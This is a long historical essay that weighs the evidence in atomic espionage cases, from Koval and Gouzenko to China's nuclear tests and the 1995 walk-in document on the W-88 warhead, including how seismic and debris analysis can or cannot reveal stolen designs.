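George Koval became publicly known because the Russian government honoured him. Born in Iowa, he moved to the Soviet Union as a young man, trained with the GRU and returned to the United States under its direction. The US Army drafted him and sent him to Oak Ridge. He then worked at Dayton, Ohio, where the Manhattan Project produced polonium for the small device that released neutrons to start the bomb's chain reaction. He left for the Soviet Union in 1948. In the 1950s, FBI agents questioned people who had known him, but the Bureau kept its suspicions secret.

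In November 2007 President Putin posthumously made Koval a Hero of the Russian Federation, and the Kremlin credited him with considerably speeding up the Soviet bomb. The award is good evidence that Koval worked for the GRU but weak evidence of how much he contributed, because a government has no reason to play down the work of spies it is honoring. Even fairly specific evidence of the theft is hard to tie to him. In 1944 the FBI secretly searched the New York apartment of Arthur Adams, a GRU officer, and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. Klehr and Haynes think the notes could have come from either Koval or Seborer.

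| Person | Access | Officials first suspected espionage | The public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Nunn May | Atomic research in Canada | September 1945 | 1946 |
| Melita Norwood | Papers on metals for British reactors | 1965, leaving aside the 1938 case | September 1999 |
| Oscar Seborer | Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | Late 1954 | 2019 |
| George Koval | Oak Ridge and Dayton | 1950s | November 2007 |

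In the last three cases, the public learned from the archive or the medal what a security service had suspected for more than thirty years.

### Testing papers and notes

Gouzenko's evidence was the easiest to test, because he brought original documents and investigators could reach many of the people in them. The papers included five handwritten sheets that copied or summarised secret telegrams to the Canadian government. Gouzenko named the writer as Emma Woikin, a cipher clerk at Canada's Department of External Affairs. She acknowledged the handwriting as hers, according to the Royal Commission's *Emma Woikin, Ottawa* (1946).

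Gouzenko had also told the commissioners about a telegram that described a hiding place in a dentist's washroom. When they asked Woikin about it, she replied, "Well, seeing that you know, yes," and added that she had left her papers under the cover of the tank. Gouzenko believed she was having her teeth treated there, but she said she wasn't. This disagreement makes her account slightly more credible, since a witness who was agreeing with everything would probably have agreed with that too.

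The commissioners also had two other translators retranslate the Russian documents, because Gouzenko had suggested changes to the first translations. The new ones differed very little in substance. Historians have had more difficulty working with the same papers. In 2018 the Canadian Security Intelligence Service released 818 pages in answer to a request for Gouzenko's documents, and Canada Declassified, an archive at the University of Toronto, found almost no indication of where in the files the pages had come from.

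Nobody could compare Mitrokhin's notes with the originals, which were in Moscow, so MI5 compared his chapter on Britain with espionage cases it already knew about. Norwood's case was a good test because MI5's conclusion about her was still secret in 1992, so Mitrokhin could not have read about it in a newspaper and written his notes on HOLA to fit. Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament's proceedings, reports that the Prime Minister considered the authenticity of his information "proved beyond doubt". The Home Secretary told Parliament that the notes had also cleared some suspects (Hansard, 1999).

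Mitrokhin's notes were genuine but contained errors. He garbled the name of the civil servant Norwood was said to have recruited, and he often could not clear up obscure entries because he had not worked on the cases himself. The KGB files could be misleading too, since officers had reason to exaggerate the value of their agents' information to impress headquarters. The KGB regarded Norwood as an important spy, but MI5 later judged that her information was of marginal value to the Soviet bomb.

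Vassiliev's notebooks have the same problem, since outsiders cannot consult the files he read. They agree with Venona on important points, such as identifying MLAD as Theodore Hall and CALIBRE as David Greenglass. This agreement gives the notebooks only limited support, because the US government had published the cables years before the notebooks appeared, and a sceptic could suppose that somebody had adjusted the notes to match.

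The Seborer case is a better test. The notebooks became public two years before the FBI released its files, and Needleman had spoken to Childs four decades before Vassiliev entered the archive, so it is hard to see how a forger could have made the two accounts fit together. Both describe brothers, one of whom had been at Los Alamos, who were in contact with the Soviets through a man connected with Amtorg. In 1947 Moscow wanted to know whether GODSEND could return to Los Alamos, and in May of that year Oscar Seborer applied for a civilian job at the laboratory.

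The Seborers do not match the KGB's group exactly, because there were four brothers and the group had three. Klehr and Haynes assign the other two cover names to Max and Stuart and leave out Noah. The FBI confirmed Childs's account of the conversation about New Mexico through a microphone in Needleman's office, although Needleman could still have been exaggerating what Oscar had done.

Archives outside Russia occasionally provide another check. In the Lithuanian Special Archives, the journalist Richard Kerbaj found the service card of Oleg Lyalin, a KGB officer who defected in London in 1971. The card records Lyalin's assignments and confirms that he was a genuine defector. His case had nothing to do with the bomb, but a similar card could help verify an atomic spy's handler.

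A source's motives matter most when there are no documents to check. Mitrokhin wanted to damage the old KGB and made publication a condition of his cooperation, so he had little to gain from protecting its agents. KGB officers who published memoirs in the early 1990s had more reason to protect them. They described an unidentified spy at Los Alamos called PERSEUS, later renamed MLAD, and some students of Soviet espionage believed them. The Venona cables, released in 1995, showed that MLAD was Hall. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Russian intelligence had invented PERSEUS, with traits unlike Hall's, to protect Hall while he was alive and not yet publicly exposed.

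### Pavel Sudoplatov against the physicists

Pavel Sudoplatov, a retired general of Soviet state security who had organised the murder of Leon Trotsky, made the most sensational claims of the period. In *Special Tasks* (1994), a memoir written with his son and the American writers Jerrold and Leona Schecter, he claimed that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, had knowingly helped Soviet intelligence obtain atomic secrets, and he made similar claims about Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Niels Bohr. If he was right, some of the most senior scientists connected with the project had helped Moscow, and the known spies accounted for only a small part of the espionage.

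Sudoplatov had run a department that handled atomic intelligence, so he could have known things that no released document showed. But he was in his eighties and recalling events from half a century earlier. The Russian foreign intelligence service responded that he had dealt with atomic matters for only about a year, from September 1945. By then the wartime espionage he described was over. The service had its own interest in the matter, so its word alone could not settle it.

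Sudoplatov's story about Bohr was easier to check. In November 1945 a Soviet physicist, Yakov Terletsky, visited Bohr in Copenhagen with a list of questions. According to Sudoplatov, the Soviets had built a reactor and could not get it to work, and Bohr showed Terletsky what was wrong. But the first Soviet reactor was not finished until December 1946, more than a year after the visit. In the surviving Soviet record of the conversation, Bohr's answers are general and go little beyond the Smyth Report, the official account of the bomb project that the US government had published in August 1945.

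In 1995 the FBI stated that it had no credible evidence of atomic espionage by Bohr, Fermi, Oppenheimer or Szilard. This lack of evidence could not prove Oppenheimer innocent, and his many communist friends had made him a natural suspect. Vassiliev's notebooks provided more direct evidence, because they contain KGB complaints about its lack of success with him. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev concluded in their 2009 book on the notebooks that Soviet intelligence had repeatedly tried and failed to recruit him.

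## Can a stolen warhead design be recognised in another country's nuclear tests?

A country that steals a bomb design will probably want to test it, and a nuclear explosion is hard to hide. Foreign governments can therefore learn something about the weapon from the test, without a defector or a broken code. How much they can learn depends mainly on whether the explosion is in the open air or underground.

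### What the debris shows

An explosion in the atmosphere scatters the remains of the bomb as dust, and the wind carries some of it across borders. Aircraft can collect the dust on filters, and chemists can work out what the bomb contained. Uranium-235 and plutonium split into somewhat different mixtures of fragments, which helps identify the fuel. Some fragments decay within days and others over years, so their proportions give an approximate date for the explosion. Lithium-6 in the dust suggests thermonuclear fuel.

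China's early tests show how useful debris analysis can be. Reed (2008), in *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996*, recounts that debris from the first test, in October 1964, astonished American analysts because it contained no plutonium. The four earlier nuclear powers had all used plutonium in their first tests. In December 1967 China exploded a device that left uranium and lithium-6 in its debris but yielded only 10 to 20 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). Reed lists it as an apparent hydrogen bomb failure. Analysts who measured only the yield could have mistaken it for an ordinary atomic bomb.

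Debris from a nuclear test reveals much less about how a designer arranged the materials than about what the materials were. Analysts can sometimes infer the general type of weapon, such as a two-stage one, but the debris doesn't preserve the dimensions of the parts.

### What a seismograph shows

China conducted its first underground test in 1969 and its last atmospheric test in October 1980. A deep enough shaft or tunnel traps nearly all the debris. Chinese engineers told Danny Stillman, who ran technical intelligence at Los Alamos and toured their test site in 1990, that they calculated the depth in metres as 120 times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. That is about 260 metres for 10 kilotons and 560 metres for 100.

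A distant observer is then left mainly with the shaking of the ground. Seismologists can locate the explosion, usually tell it from an earthquake by the pattern of its waves, and estimate its yield from its magnitude. The usual relation is

m = a + b log₁₀(Y),

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. The constant *a* depends largely on the rock and on how well the explosion shakes it, and *b* is the slope, which seismologists commonly take to be about 0.75 for explosions in hard rock. Solving for the yield gives Y = 10^((m − a)/b). An error of 0.2 in the magnitude therefore multiplies or divides the estimated yield by 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.8. If the best estimate is 100 kilotons, the true figure could easily be 55 or 180.

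An error in *a* has the same effect, so American scientists wanted rock samples from the Chinese test site. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited the site, Lop Nur, as a private citizen in 1982 and asked if he could take some drill cores home. Hecker (2026) quotes him in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* as saying that his old colleagues needed to know what the ground was like.

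Published yields for the same explosion still differ widely. Reed's table gives 420 kilotons for the Chinese test of 21 May 1992, while the encyclopedia article *Nuclear weapons of China* gives 660 to 1,000. If magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, a difference of only 0.15 to 0.28 in magnitude would explain the whole discrepancy.

A nuclear explosion can go unnoticed if a much larger one is set off at the same time. On 8 June 1996 China fired two devices at once, one of 5 kilotons and one of 90. The smaller one added less than 0.02 to the seismic magnitude, far too little to notice. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, credits a book published in 2025 with showing that there were two devices, although Reed had already listed both in 2008.

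A country can also weaken the seismic signal by exploding the device in a large cavity, which is called decoupling. In February 2026 American officials alleged that China had carried out a secret test on 22 June 2020, with a seismic magnitude of 2.75. They estimated its yield at 10 tons if the device had been packed tightly in hard rock. *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability* (Schneider, 2026) reports an official's estimate that decoupling could reduce the signal by a factor of 20 to 40 or more, so a 400-ton explosion might have produced the same tremor.

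The seismic signal contains no information about the warhead's weight or shape. A heavy device and a light one produce similar signals if they have the same yield and are buried in the same way. But designs such as the W-88 are valuable because they are compact, so an analyst who wants to know whether China has such a warhead has to combine the yield with a weight from another source, such as missile flight tests, a document or a scientist who discloses it.

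Much of what outsiders know about the purpose of each Chinese test came from what Chinese scientists told Stillman during his visits and in later conversations. They gave him the date, purpose and yield of every test, and Reed based the comments in his table on their remarks. Reed thinks they mainly wanted recognition for good work they had never been able to publish.

### The Soviet test of August 1949

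The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of Fat Man, so if debris could reveal a theft, this should have been the easiest case. On 3 September 1949, five days after the explosion, an American weather plane picked up radioactive dust over the North Pacific. The Naval Research Laboratory found more in rainwater. Radiochemists dated the explosion to the end of August and found that the bomb had used plutonium. President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

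Investigators identified Klaus Fuchs from the decrypted cables, not from any of this. Plutonium would have been poor evidence of theft anyway. Plutonium from a reactor contains an isotope that splits spontaneously, which spoils the simpler method of firing one piece of fuel into another, so any country with a reactor and a competent group of physicists would probably have arrived at implosion. It would also have known since Nagasaki that a plutonium bomb worked.

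The timing of the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, gave more reason to suspect espionage than its radioactive debris did. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and it already knew from Igor Gouzenko that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. But the early test could also have meant that the forecast was wrong. Historians can now call the Soviet device a near copy of the American one because Klaus Fuchs confessed and Soviet physicists acknowledged decades later that they had used the American design.

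Fuchs may also have helped China. According to Reed, he met Qian Sanqiang, a leader of the Chinese bomb project, in East Germany in July 1959, soon after his release from prison, and taught him how Fat Man worked. The evidence for the meeting is thin. Reed cites a website and a colleague of Stillman's who recalled reading about it in an unclassified publication. Even if the meeting happened, debris from China's first bomb could not have shown it, because that bomb used implosion with uranium, while Fat Man used plutonium.

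### The neutron bomb and Tiger Trap

A neutron bomb is a small thermonuclear weapon that releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast. The United States began researching them in the 1950s, and its W-70 warhead for a short-range missile included a neutron version. China successfully tested a neutron bomb on 29 September 1988. Two years later, the American press reported that China had stolen neutron bomb data from the Livermore laboratory. The FBI code-named its inquiry Tiger Trap.

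The Congressional Research Service places the loss in the late 1970s to early 1980s and says that the FBI began investigating "perhaps in 1986". But it also reports that Wen Ho Lee telephoned the Livermore suspect in 1982 and said he hadn't known about the FBI's investigation at the time, which implies that one was already under way. Both dates are before the 1988 test, so the test can't have alerted the FBI. At most it gave investigators a reason to think that the loss had mattered.

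The test's small seismic signal would not have shown an observer that the device was a neutron bomb, let alone whose design it used. China fired the device in a tunnel, and Reed puts its yield at 2 kilotons. Schneider, citing Zhang's book, reports that Chinese neutron bombs of 1 to 2 kilotons produced seismic signals like those of 300- to 500-ton explosions. He attributes the difference to the large share of energy that such weapons release as fast neutrons.

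China had hardly concealed its interest in neutron bombs. Ray's study of the programme from Chinese sources, *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* (2015), describes a poem that General Zhang Aiping, the head of strategic weapons development, published in the *People's Daily* in September 1977. In it he called neutron bombs "not difficult". In 1980 he told a visiting Los Alamos physicist that China needed them against a Soviet invasion.

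They turned out to be fairly difficult. Reed's table lists the attempts:

| Date | Yield (kilotons) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1982 | 1 | Failure |
| 4 May 1983 | 1 | Failure |
| 6 October 1983 | 15.1 | Failure |
| 3 October 1984 | 12 | Failure |
| 19 December 1984 | 2–5 | Success with a new approach |
| 29 September 1988 | 2 | Success in the final test |

Four failures in two years make it unlikely that the designers were working from a complete American blueprint, but they don't rule out a partial one. China could have stolen a few useful facts before 1982 that weren't enough to make the first designs work, or obtained something in time for the new approach of December 1984. Ray describes a group at the weapons academy that pursued a "new approach" favoured by Zhou Guangzhao, a former director who had left in 1980, but doesn't identify it as the one that worked.

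Most of the Chinese memoirs appeared from 2000 onwards, after a committee of the US Congress had publicly accused China of theft. Ray warns that they all stress self-reliance and never mention foreign designs. He also uses a document written years before any public accusation. In November 1985 Deng Jiaxian, who had directed the academy, filled in a Communist Party form in hospital and listed the successful tests of neutron bomb principles among his achievements. The form is good evidence for the date of the breakthrough, but it does not show where the ideas came from.

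Tiger Trap was reportedly still open in 2000. Katrina Leung, a paid FBI informant who had a relationship with its lead agent, allegedly told China about the case in 1990. She later pleaded guilty to making false statements and a tax offence, not to espionage. According to press reports, an American spy said in early 1996 that China had sought more neutron bomb data in 1995. Some took this as a sign that the 1988 test had failed, but Reed and Ray both describe the test as a success.

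### The tests of 1992 to 1996

China's next series of tests led to a much larger controversy. In early 1995, analysts at Los Alamos concluded that China had made a leap in warhead design, probably by copying American work. The Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update 1999* (1999) gives a public version of the claim, reporting that US analysts believed China had tested a warhead in the mid-1990s with characteristics similar to the W-88's.

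Some evidence supported their reasoning. China was developing the DF-31, a mobile missile that needed a smaller warhead than its older, liquid-fuelled ones. Declassified CIA reports cited by Schneider linked several of the tests to new warheads for long-range missiles. According to Reed's table, the test of 25 September 1992 was the first with a "sophisticated" primary. If the W-88 secrets had leaked between 1984 and 1988, as the press later reported, Chinese designers would have had four to eight years to use them before that test. China also tested only 46 devices in all, compared with 1,054 for the United States, and designers who already know that a compact design works can skip many experiments.

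The tests may not have aroused suspicion by themselves. In the Congressional Research Service's account, suspicion about the W-88 came first. The well-known Chinese document in the affair also reached the CIA in 1995. If the analysts reached their conclusion before they knew of the document, it would be independent confirmation. If they re-examined the tests with the document in mind, they might have found a resemblance because they were looking for one, as the FBI might have done with the cover names in the Venona cables.

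Researchers have interpreted the same Chinese tests very differently. Reed relied on what Chinese scientists told Stillman and on talks with leaders of the weapons academy. Hui Zhang, a Beijing-trained physicist at Harvard, used Chinese-language publications for his technical history, *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (2025). Hecker and Schneider report some of Zhang's findings, which differ from Reed's for several explosions.

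| Date | Yield in Reed's table (kilotons) | Purpose according to Reed | Purpose according to Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 1992 | 420 | Reduced-yield test related to a device of 1980 | Apparently a new, light warhead of 425 kilotons |
| 7 October 1994 | 90 | Safety and reliability | Key principles of advanced second-generation warheads |
| 29 July 1996 | 10 | Possibly a final test of safer explosives | Demonstration of safer explosives |

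Schneider dates the light warhead's test only to 1992, but no other test that year came close to its yield. In the first two rows, the accounts give roughly the same explosion size, or at least the same date, but disagree about whether the test was routine work or a major advance, which a seismograph couldn't show.

Even someone visiting China around the time of a test could be unaware of it. Hecker spent the first week of October 1994 there as the guest of Hu Side, the director of the weapons academy. The academy fired the 7 October device that week, but Hecker didn't know until later. His hosts had told him they wanted a few more tests to make their weapons safer.

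### How light was the warhead?

The resemblance of the DF-31's warhead to the W-88 depends on its weight, and estimates of that vary widely. The Congressional Research Service cited a reported weight of 700 kilograms. Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist, estimated in 2004 that Chinese warheads developed by about 1990 weighed around 500 kilograms. Zhang puts the DF-31's warhead, which he calls the 535, at 210 kilograms.

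For a yield of 425 kilotons, these weights give the following results:

| Assumed weight | Yield per kilogram |
|---|---|
| 700 kg | 0.6 kilotons |
| 500 kg | 0.85 kilotons |
| 210 kg | 2.0 kilotons |

The same explosion could come from an unremarkable warhead or from one in the same class as the best American design. Some of the spread in the weight estimates may arise because only some of them include parts of the missile's re-entry vehicle. An error of 0.2 in the magnitude adds a further uncertainty of a factor of 1.8 in either direction. Anyone who recognised a W-88 in the tests must have had a fairly good idea of the warhead's weight, which they couldn't have learned from the tests.

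Zhang describes a second warhead from this period, for the larger DF-41 missile. Its real name is unknown, so he calls it the 5×5. It weighed 95 kilograms, yielded 95 kilotons and had an oval primary, unlike the 535's round one. He estimates that the 535 was 80 per cent as efficient as the W-88, and that the 5×5 was 90 per cent as efficient as the W-76, an older American submarine warhead.

### Theft, published hints or the same physics?

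Two countries may have similar warheads because one stole from the other, because both read the same publications, or because both faced the same problem and solved it in the same way. Any warhead for a mobile missile has to be light and narrow, and there is a limited number of ways to make a small primary that still sets off the secondary. Good physicists with similar requirements are therefore likely to arrive at similar designs sometimes.

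A general resemblance between two warheads is weak evidence of theft. Evidence multiplies the odds of theft by its probability if there was a theft, divided by its probability if there wasn't. If a thief would certainly end up with a compact warhead, and a country working alone would have an even chance, finding a compact warhead only doubles the odds. If investigators instead find the exact measurement of a part, which a thief would certainly match but an independent designer would match only one time in a thousand, the odds rise a thousandfold. These figures are invented to illustrate a real difference. Seismic signals provide the weaker kind of evidence, because they indicate general capability rather than exact measurements.

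China was already trying to make its warheads smaller in the 1970s, well before the supposed leak of the W-88 design, according to Ray's sources. By 1976 the designers were stuck on the primary and on how to ignite the fusion fuel. They combined the neutron bomb and miniaturisation programmes because both needed a small primary, and tested the common principles between 1982 and 1984. In 1986 Yu Min, their leading theorist, reported that after ten years they still had to turn the results into usable weapons.

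The timing of the later tests can also be explained without espionage. In 1986 Deng Jiaxian and two colleagues warned China's leaders that other nuclear powers might soon agree to ban testing, and asked for money to finish the new designs first. The leaders agreed, and a rush of tests in the early 1990s is what one would expect from that plan. China signed the test ban treaty in September 1996, two months after its last test.

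China went from its first atomic bomb to a full hydrogen bomb in 32 months, while the Americans took 86. It did so by 1967, long before the thefts of the 1980s. This speed is limited evidence that China worked independently, because Reed thinks Yu Min probably had help from foreign intelligence, measurements of other countries' tests and a huge library of Western publications.

Stillman combined these explanations. Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game* reports his view that the Chinese had collected papers, data and people from the open scientific world and built up their technology "one graduate student at a time". He also credited espionage and talent. This seems the most plausible account of the programme as a whole, but it makes the W-88 question harder to answer. If a designer learns a useful fact from a stolen document, a conference and a colleague back from an American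 university, the finished warhead won't show which source mattered.

### What Zhang's book changes

Zhang's book makes the strongest case so far that China could have miniaturised its warheads without copying American ones. Zhao (2026), reviewing the book in *The Bomb is Back*, says that Zhang uses open sources to reconstruct the aims and results of all 46 Chinese tests, along with the roles of individual scientists and officials. A step-by-step record with delays and dead ends looks more like research than copying. Hecker finds that Zhang's account supports a 1999 official panel, which concluded that China had obtained American secrets by espionage but had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy warheads.

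Schneider, who favours a return to American nuclear testing, uses the same book to argue that China may have benefited from espionage. Zhang largely denies any significant benefit, but Schneider considers Zhang's figures consistent with one. If the 535 comes close to the W-88 and the 5×5 to the W-76, he argues, they could well be Chinese versions of those weapons, at least in their secondaries. He adds that a warhead based on an American design need not be an exact copy, because the Chinese would have adapted it to their own needs.

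That is true, but it makes his theory very hard to test, because a Chinese warhead that matched the W-88 would count as a copy and one that fell 20 per cent short counts as an adaptation. Zhang's position has a similar weakness. His Chinese sources had every reason to leave out foreign help, so we would expect them not to mention it whether or not there was any. The detailed chronology is harder to dismiss, because it shows a working programme with its own problems and people, but it can't show that nobody at the academy had seen an American drawing.

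Hecker has a stake in the question, since he ran Los Alamos for much of the period when the secrets supposedly leaked, and he wanted closer cooperation with the Chinese laboratories. Even so, his conclusion is cautious. He thinks nobody can tell from what is publicly known how much the stolen information helped.

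## What did the Chinese document handed over in 1995 prove?

China's nuclear tests could show at most that it was developing smaller warheads. In 1995 the United States obtained a Chinese document that contained figures for American warheads, and officials could compare those figures with their own files.

The man who brought the document was a walk-in, like Vasili Mitrokhin in 1992. He was a Chinese national who approached American officials outside China and offered to spy for them. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Had Details of U.S. Nuclear Missiles* (1999) reports that he handed his papers to diplomats, "apparently in Taiwan". NDTV's *China's Spies Are Catching Up* (2011) places the meeting at a CIA station in Southeast Asia.

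According to NDTV, the man who handed over the document told the CIA that he worked in China's nuclear programme. He said he had gone into an archive one night, stuffed hundreds of documents into a duffel bag and thrown it out of a second-storey window to avoid the guards. The bag broke, and he had to gather up the papers. *China Spy Probe Shifts to Missiles* (Pincus and Loeb, 2000) describes him as a former missile specialist who sent the documents out of China by DHL.

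He delivered about 13,000 pages, all in Chinese. CIA linguists translated the titles of the main parts, then all of a 76-page section on nuclear weapons, which had the data on American warheads. They checked the rest for useful information about Chinese missiles and decided there was none. Nobody checked whether it also contained American secrets, and the CIA did not order a full translation until after March 1999.

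### What was in the document

The document that caused the alarm was an official Chinese paper marked "Secret" and dated 1988. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that a chart in it gave the weight, dimensions and explosive yield of six American warheads, and the accuracy of the missiles that carried them. It also had freehand sketches of re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere, and top-secret details about the W-88's egg-shaped primary, which takes up less space than a round one. One official pointed out that knowing a weapon's dimensions is not the same as knowing how to build it.

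Some of this was weak evidence of espionage, because American books and magazines had published some of the details and several of the cones had appeared at military trade shows. The case for a compromise depended on the details that were still secret.

Public accounts differ slightly on which warheads were in the chart. The newspaper lists the W-56, W-67, W-72, W-78, W-87 and W-88. The U.S. House Select Committee's *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999), part of the Cox report, lists the W-62 and W-76 instead of the W-67 and W-72. The committee's version is more plausible, because the W-62 and W-76 were warheads for long-range missiles, like the other four.

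The document also ended an argument about the Chinese tests. *The Predicate*, a chapter of a Justice Department review of the W-88 case, shows that Department of Energy analysts had concluded by late May 1995, before they received the document, that China had used espionage. The weapons designers whom the Energy Department brought in that summer to check this conclusion were harder to convince, and one participant thought they would never have reached a consensus without the document. The review suggests that for the analysts, the document "acted as a mirror, reflecting what the analysts already expected to see".

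### A doubtful messenger and a true document

The CIA decided in 1996 that the walk-in was a double agent working for China's Ministry of State Security, according to the Los Angeles Times. CIA director John Deutch had been sceptical about the document since late 1995. Pincus and Loeb report that the man had failed a CIA polygraph. The FBI later interviewed him in the United States and believed he was legitimate. By October 2000 the CIA called the evidence about him "inconclusive", though it agreed that his information had proved accurate.

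People discussing the affair often treated three separate questions as one: whether the document was genuine, why the man delivered it, and where the American data in it came from.

If Chinese intelligence sent the man who delivered the document and wanted the CIA to hire him, it had to give him something the CIA would value, and it would have expected the CIA to check the material. A messenger controlled by an intelligence service therefore often has to carry some true information.

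The Americans could also check the W-88 data without trusting the man who handed over the document, because they had the correct figures. Anyone in Beijing who wrote down a secret dimension correctly almost certainly knew it, since a correct guess was extremely unlikely. So even if Chinese intelligence had put the document together specially for the CIA, it would still have shown that China had the data.

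The messenger's honesty mattered more for what the Americans could not check, such as the document's date. If it was an ordinary Chinese document from 1988, China had the data by then. If somebody prepared it for delivery, they could have put any date on it, and China might have obtained the data as late as 1995. Whoever prepared it could also have left things out, so the lack of blueprints did not show that China had none.

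### Why would China give it away?

If the FBI was right about the man, he stole the document and offered his services to the other side, rather than delivering it on China's behalf. The other pages he handed over later strengthened this explanation. The full translation showed that they had intelligence value, which officials had still denied to the Los Angeles Times in May 1999. Worthless pages would have been easier to explain as filler around a planted document. These pages appeared to include a five-year plan for China's new missiles, and one expert who knew the material called it "an embarrassment of riches". An intelligence service would probably be reluctant to give away that much, although some of it may have been out of date by 1995.

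If China sent the man who handed over the document, it might have wanted to signal that it could build better weapons than the old ones it had deployed. Putting that signal among nearly 13,000 other pages seems odd, but the CIA quickly found the nuclear section from the titles.

China might also have handed over the document to test whether its weapons data was real. An intelligence service can't easily rule out that the other side planted such data, and an alarmed American reaction would suggest that it was real. US intelligence agencies did publicly confirm the loss in April 1999, but this doesn't show that China had planned to get that confirmation. The plan would also have had aדrawback for China, because it would have warned the Americans to look for the leak.

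Delivering the warhead data may have been a mistake. Someone assembling thousands of pages to make an agent look credible could have overlooked 76 of them, since the CIA took four years to read them all. In 1997 a team led by Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, reviewed the translated part. According to one participant, the team found it "baffling" that China would have planted such valuable information with a double agent.

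None of these explanations has been established. *The Predicate* mentions the mistake and the test for a reaction, and adds no others.

### What the CIA's doubts did to the FBI's case

The CIA faxed the document to the Department of Energy but did not immediately give it to the FBI, although a law passed for 1995 required agencies to tell the FBI at once about any sign that classified information had reached a foreign power. Notra Trulock, the department's intelligence chief, had the W-88 material before it officially circulated, and Deutch complained. The FBI's New Mexico field office, which ran the investigation of Wen Ho Lee, did not receive the document until 1999.

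The CIA shared its doubts about the walk-in much faster. An FBI supervisor in Washington knew of them by 16 May 1996, two weeks before the FBI opened its full investigation. He decided to wait until the CIA and the Department of Energy finished reviewing the matter. On 29 July the CIA sent a formal notice, whose wording is still secret, to everyone who had received the document. Two days later FBI headquarters told the New Mexico office to suspend the case.

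A small group at the Department of Energy then re-examined the finding that China had obtained American data. On 19 August the department told the FBI that it stood by its analysis and that the responsible CIA offices did not disagree. The FBI quickly resumed work. Justice Department reviewers later interviewed the weapons experts who had assessed the document in 1995, and none disagreed with this outcome.

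The formal suspension lasted less than three weeks, but the CIA's doubts caused longer delays. The FBI did not question the walk-in about the W-88 until 1999, apparently because it accepted the CIA's warning. The CIA also saw less reason to hurry with the translation. Neither delay made much sense even if he was a double agent, because investigators could have checked his answers and the other 13,000 pages against American records, as they had checked the figures for the W-88.

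### Thousands of possible sources

The cables that exposed Klaus Fuchs mentioned a numbered paper, MSN-12, which only a limited group had read. The public accounts of the Chinese document contain nothing that links it to a particular American document. A warhead's weight or length is the same in every file that lists it, so a correct figure does not show which file it came from.

A great many files contained information about the W-88. Los Alamos developed the design, and the Department of Energy shared it with Livermore and with Pantex, its weapons plant in Texas. Many contractors began to see a warhead's design in the third of the seven phases from concept to retirement. The Navy had plans because it used the weapon. In September 1996 one of the government's experts told the FBI that because so many places had the information, it would be very hard to say where China had got it. A classified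 booklet kept on Navy ships and at Air Force bases also contained the W-88 details. An official told the Los Angeles Times that they "could have come from thousands of places in the U.S. government".

Searching even one laboratory was a large task. A scientist at Livermore estimated that its vaults held more than 100,000 documents. When investigators asked him to look discreetly for W-88 papers, he searched the one vault where he thought he was most likely to find them.

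The date of the loss did not narrow the search much either. The experts in 1995 assumed China could not have obtained the information before 1984. Later investigators found documents from the early 1980s that contained the same information and had circulated widely in the Department of Energy, the Department of Defense and their contractors. One of the experts called this "a blind spot" in their analysis, according to *The Predicate*. The year on the Chinese paper, if authentic, showed only the latest date by which China had the figures, since it could have had them for years before somebody put them in a chart.

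The untranslated pages turned out to contain a better clue. They showed that China had collected a large amount of classified information on American missiles and re-entry vehicles in the 1980s, which officials thought was much more likely to have come from missile builders or the Defense Department than from a nuclear laboratory. The FBI had already widened its inquiry beyond Los Alamos in April 1999, and in 2000 it shifted its attention to missile secrets and the Defense Department, according to the Congressional Research Service.

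Three hundred investigators from eleven agencies worked on the case. They interviewed the walk-in, who could not tell them where the W-88 data had come from. NDTV reports that they gave up after four years without finding the source.

### The Cox Committee and its critics

The House committee chaired by Christopher Cox accepted the CIA's view that Chinese intelligence had directed the walk-in. But it also reported that government analysts had found American design information in the document.

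The committee blamed the national weapons laboratories, but the document did not show that the data had come from them, because it could have come from any of thousands of copies. The committee also wrote that the walk-in's information had "definitely confirmed" suspicions, first raised by China's nuclear tests of 1992 to 1996, that China had stolen warhead designs. The document was good evidence that China had W-88 information, but it did not show that the tested warheads used it.

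John Spratt, a Democratic member of the committee, thought it had worked too fast. Spratt, in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, explains that its staff learned of the W-88 loss only in mid-October 1998, and that it held two hearings on the subject. It relied on a few witnesses who lacked the technical background to judge what China had obtained, and did not check their testimony with weapons experts at the laboratories. He contrasts the report's sweeping language with the intelligence agencies' estimate:

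| Warheads | Information lost, according to the committee | Information lost, according to the intelligence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| W-88 | Design information, 1984–1992 | Design information on the warhead and its re-entry vehicle, 1984–1988 |
| W-62, W-76, W-78, W-87 | Classified information, before 1995 | Classified information on re-entry vehicles and weight-to-yield ratios, but not designs, 1984–1988 |

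Apart from the W-70, which was part of an earlier case, the W-88 was the only American warhead for which the estimate included design information, though the report's overview could easily lead a reader to conclude that China had the designs of all the most advanced ones. The physicist Richard Garwin notes in *Why China Won't Build U.S. Warheads* that the hard information about China's knowledge of the W-88 came from the walk-in's document, and that the intelligence agencies did not know whether China had any blueprints.

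Neither critic denies that China obtained secret information. Their case against the committee is strong because the document contained measurements and sketches, and the broader claims about designs needed other evidence.

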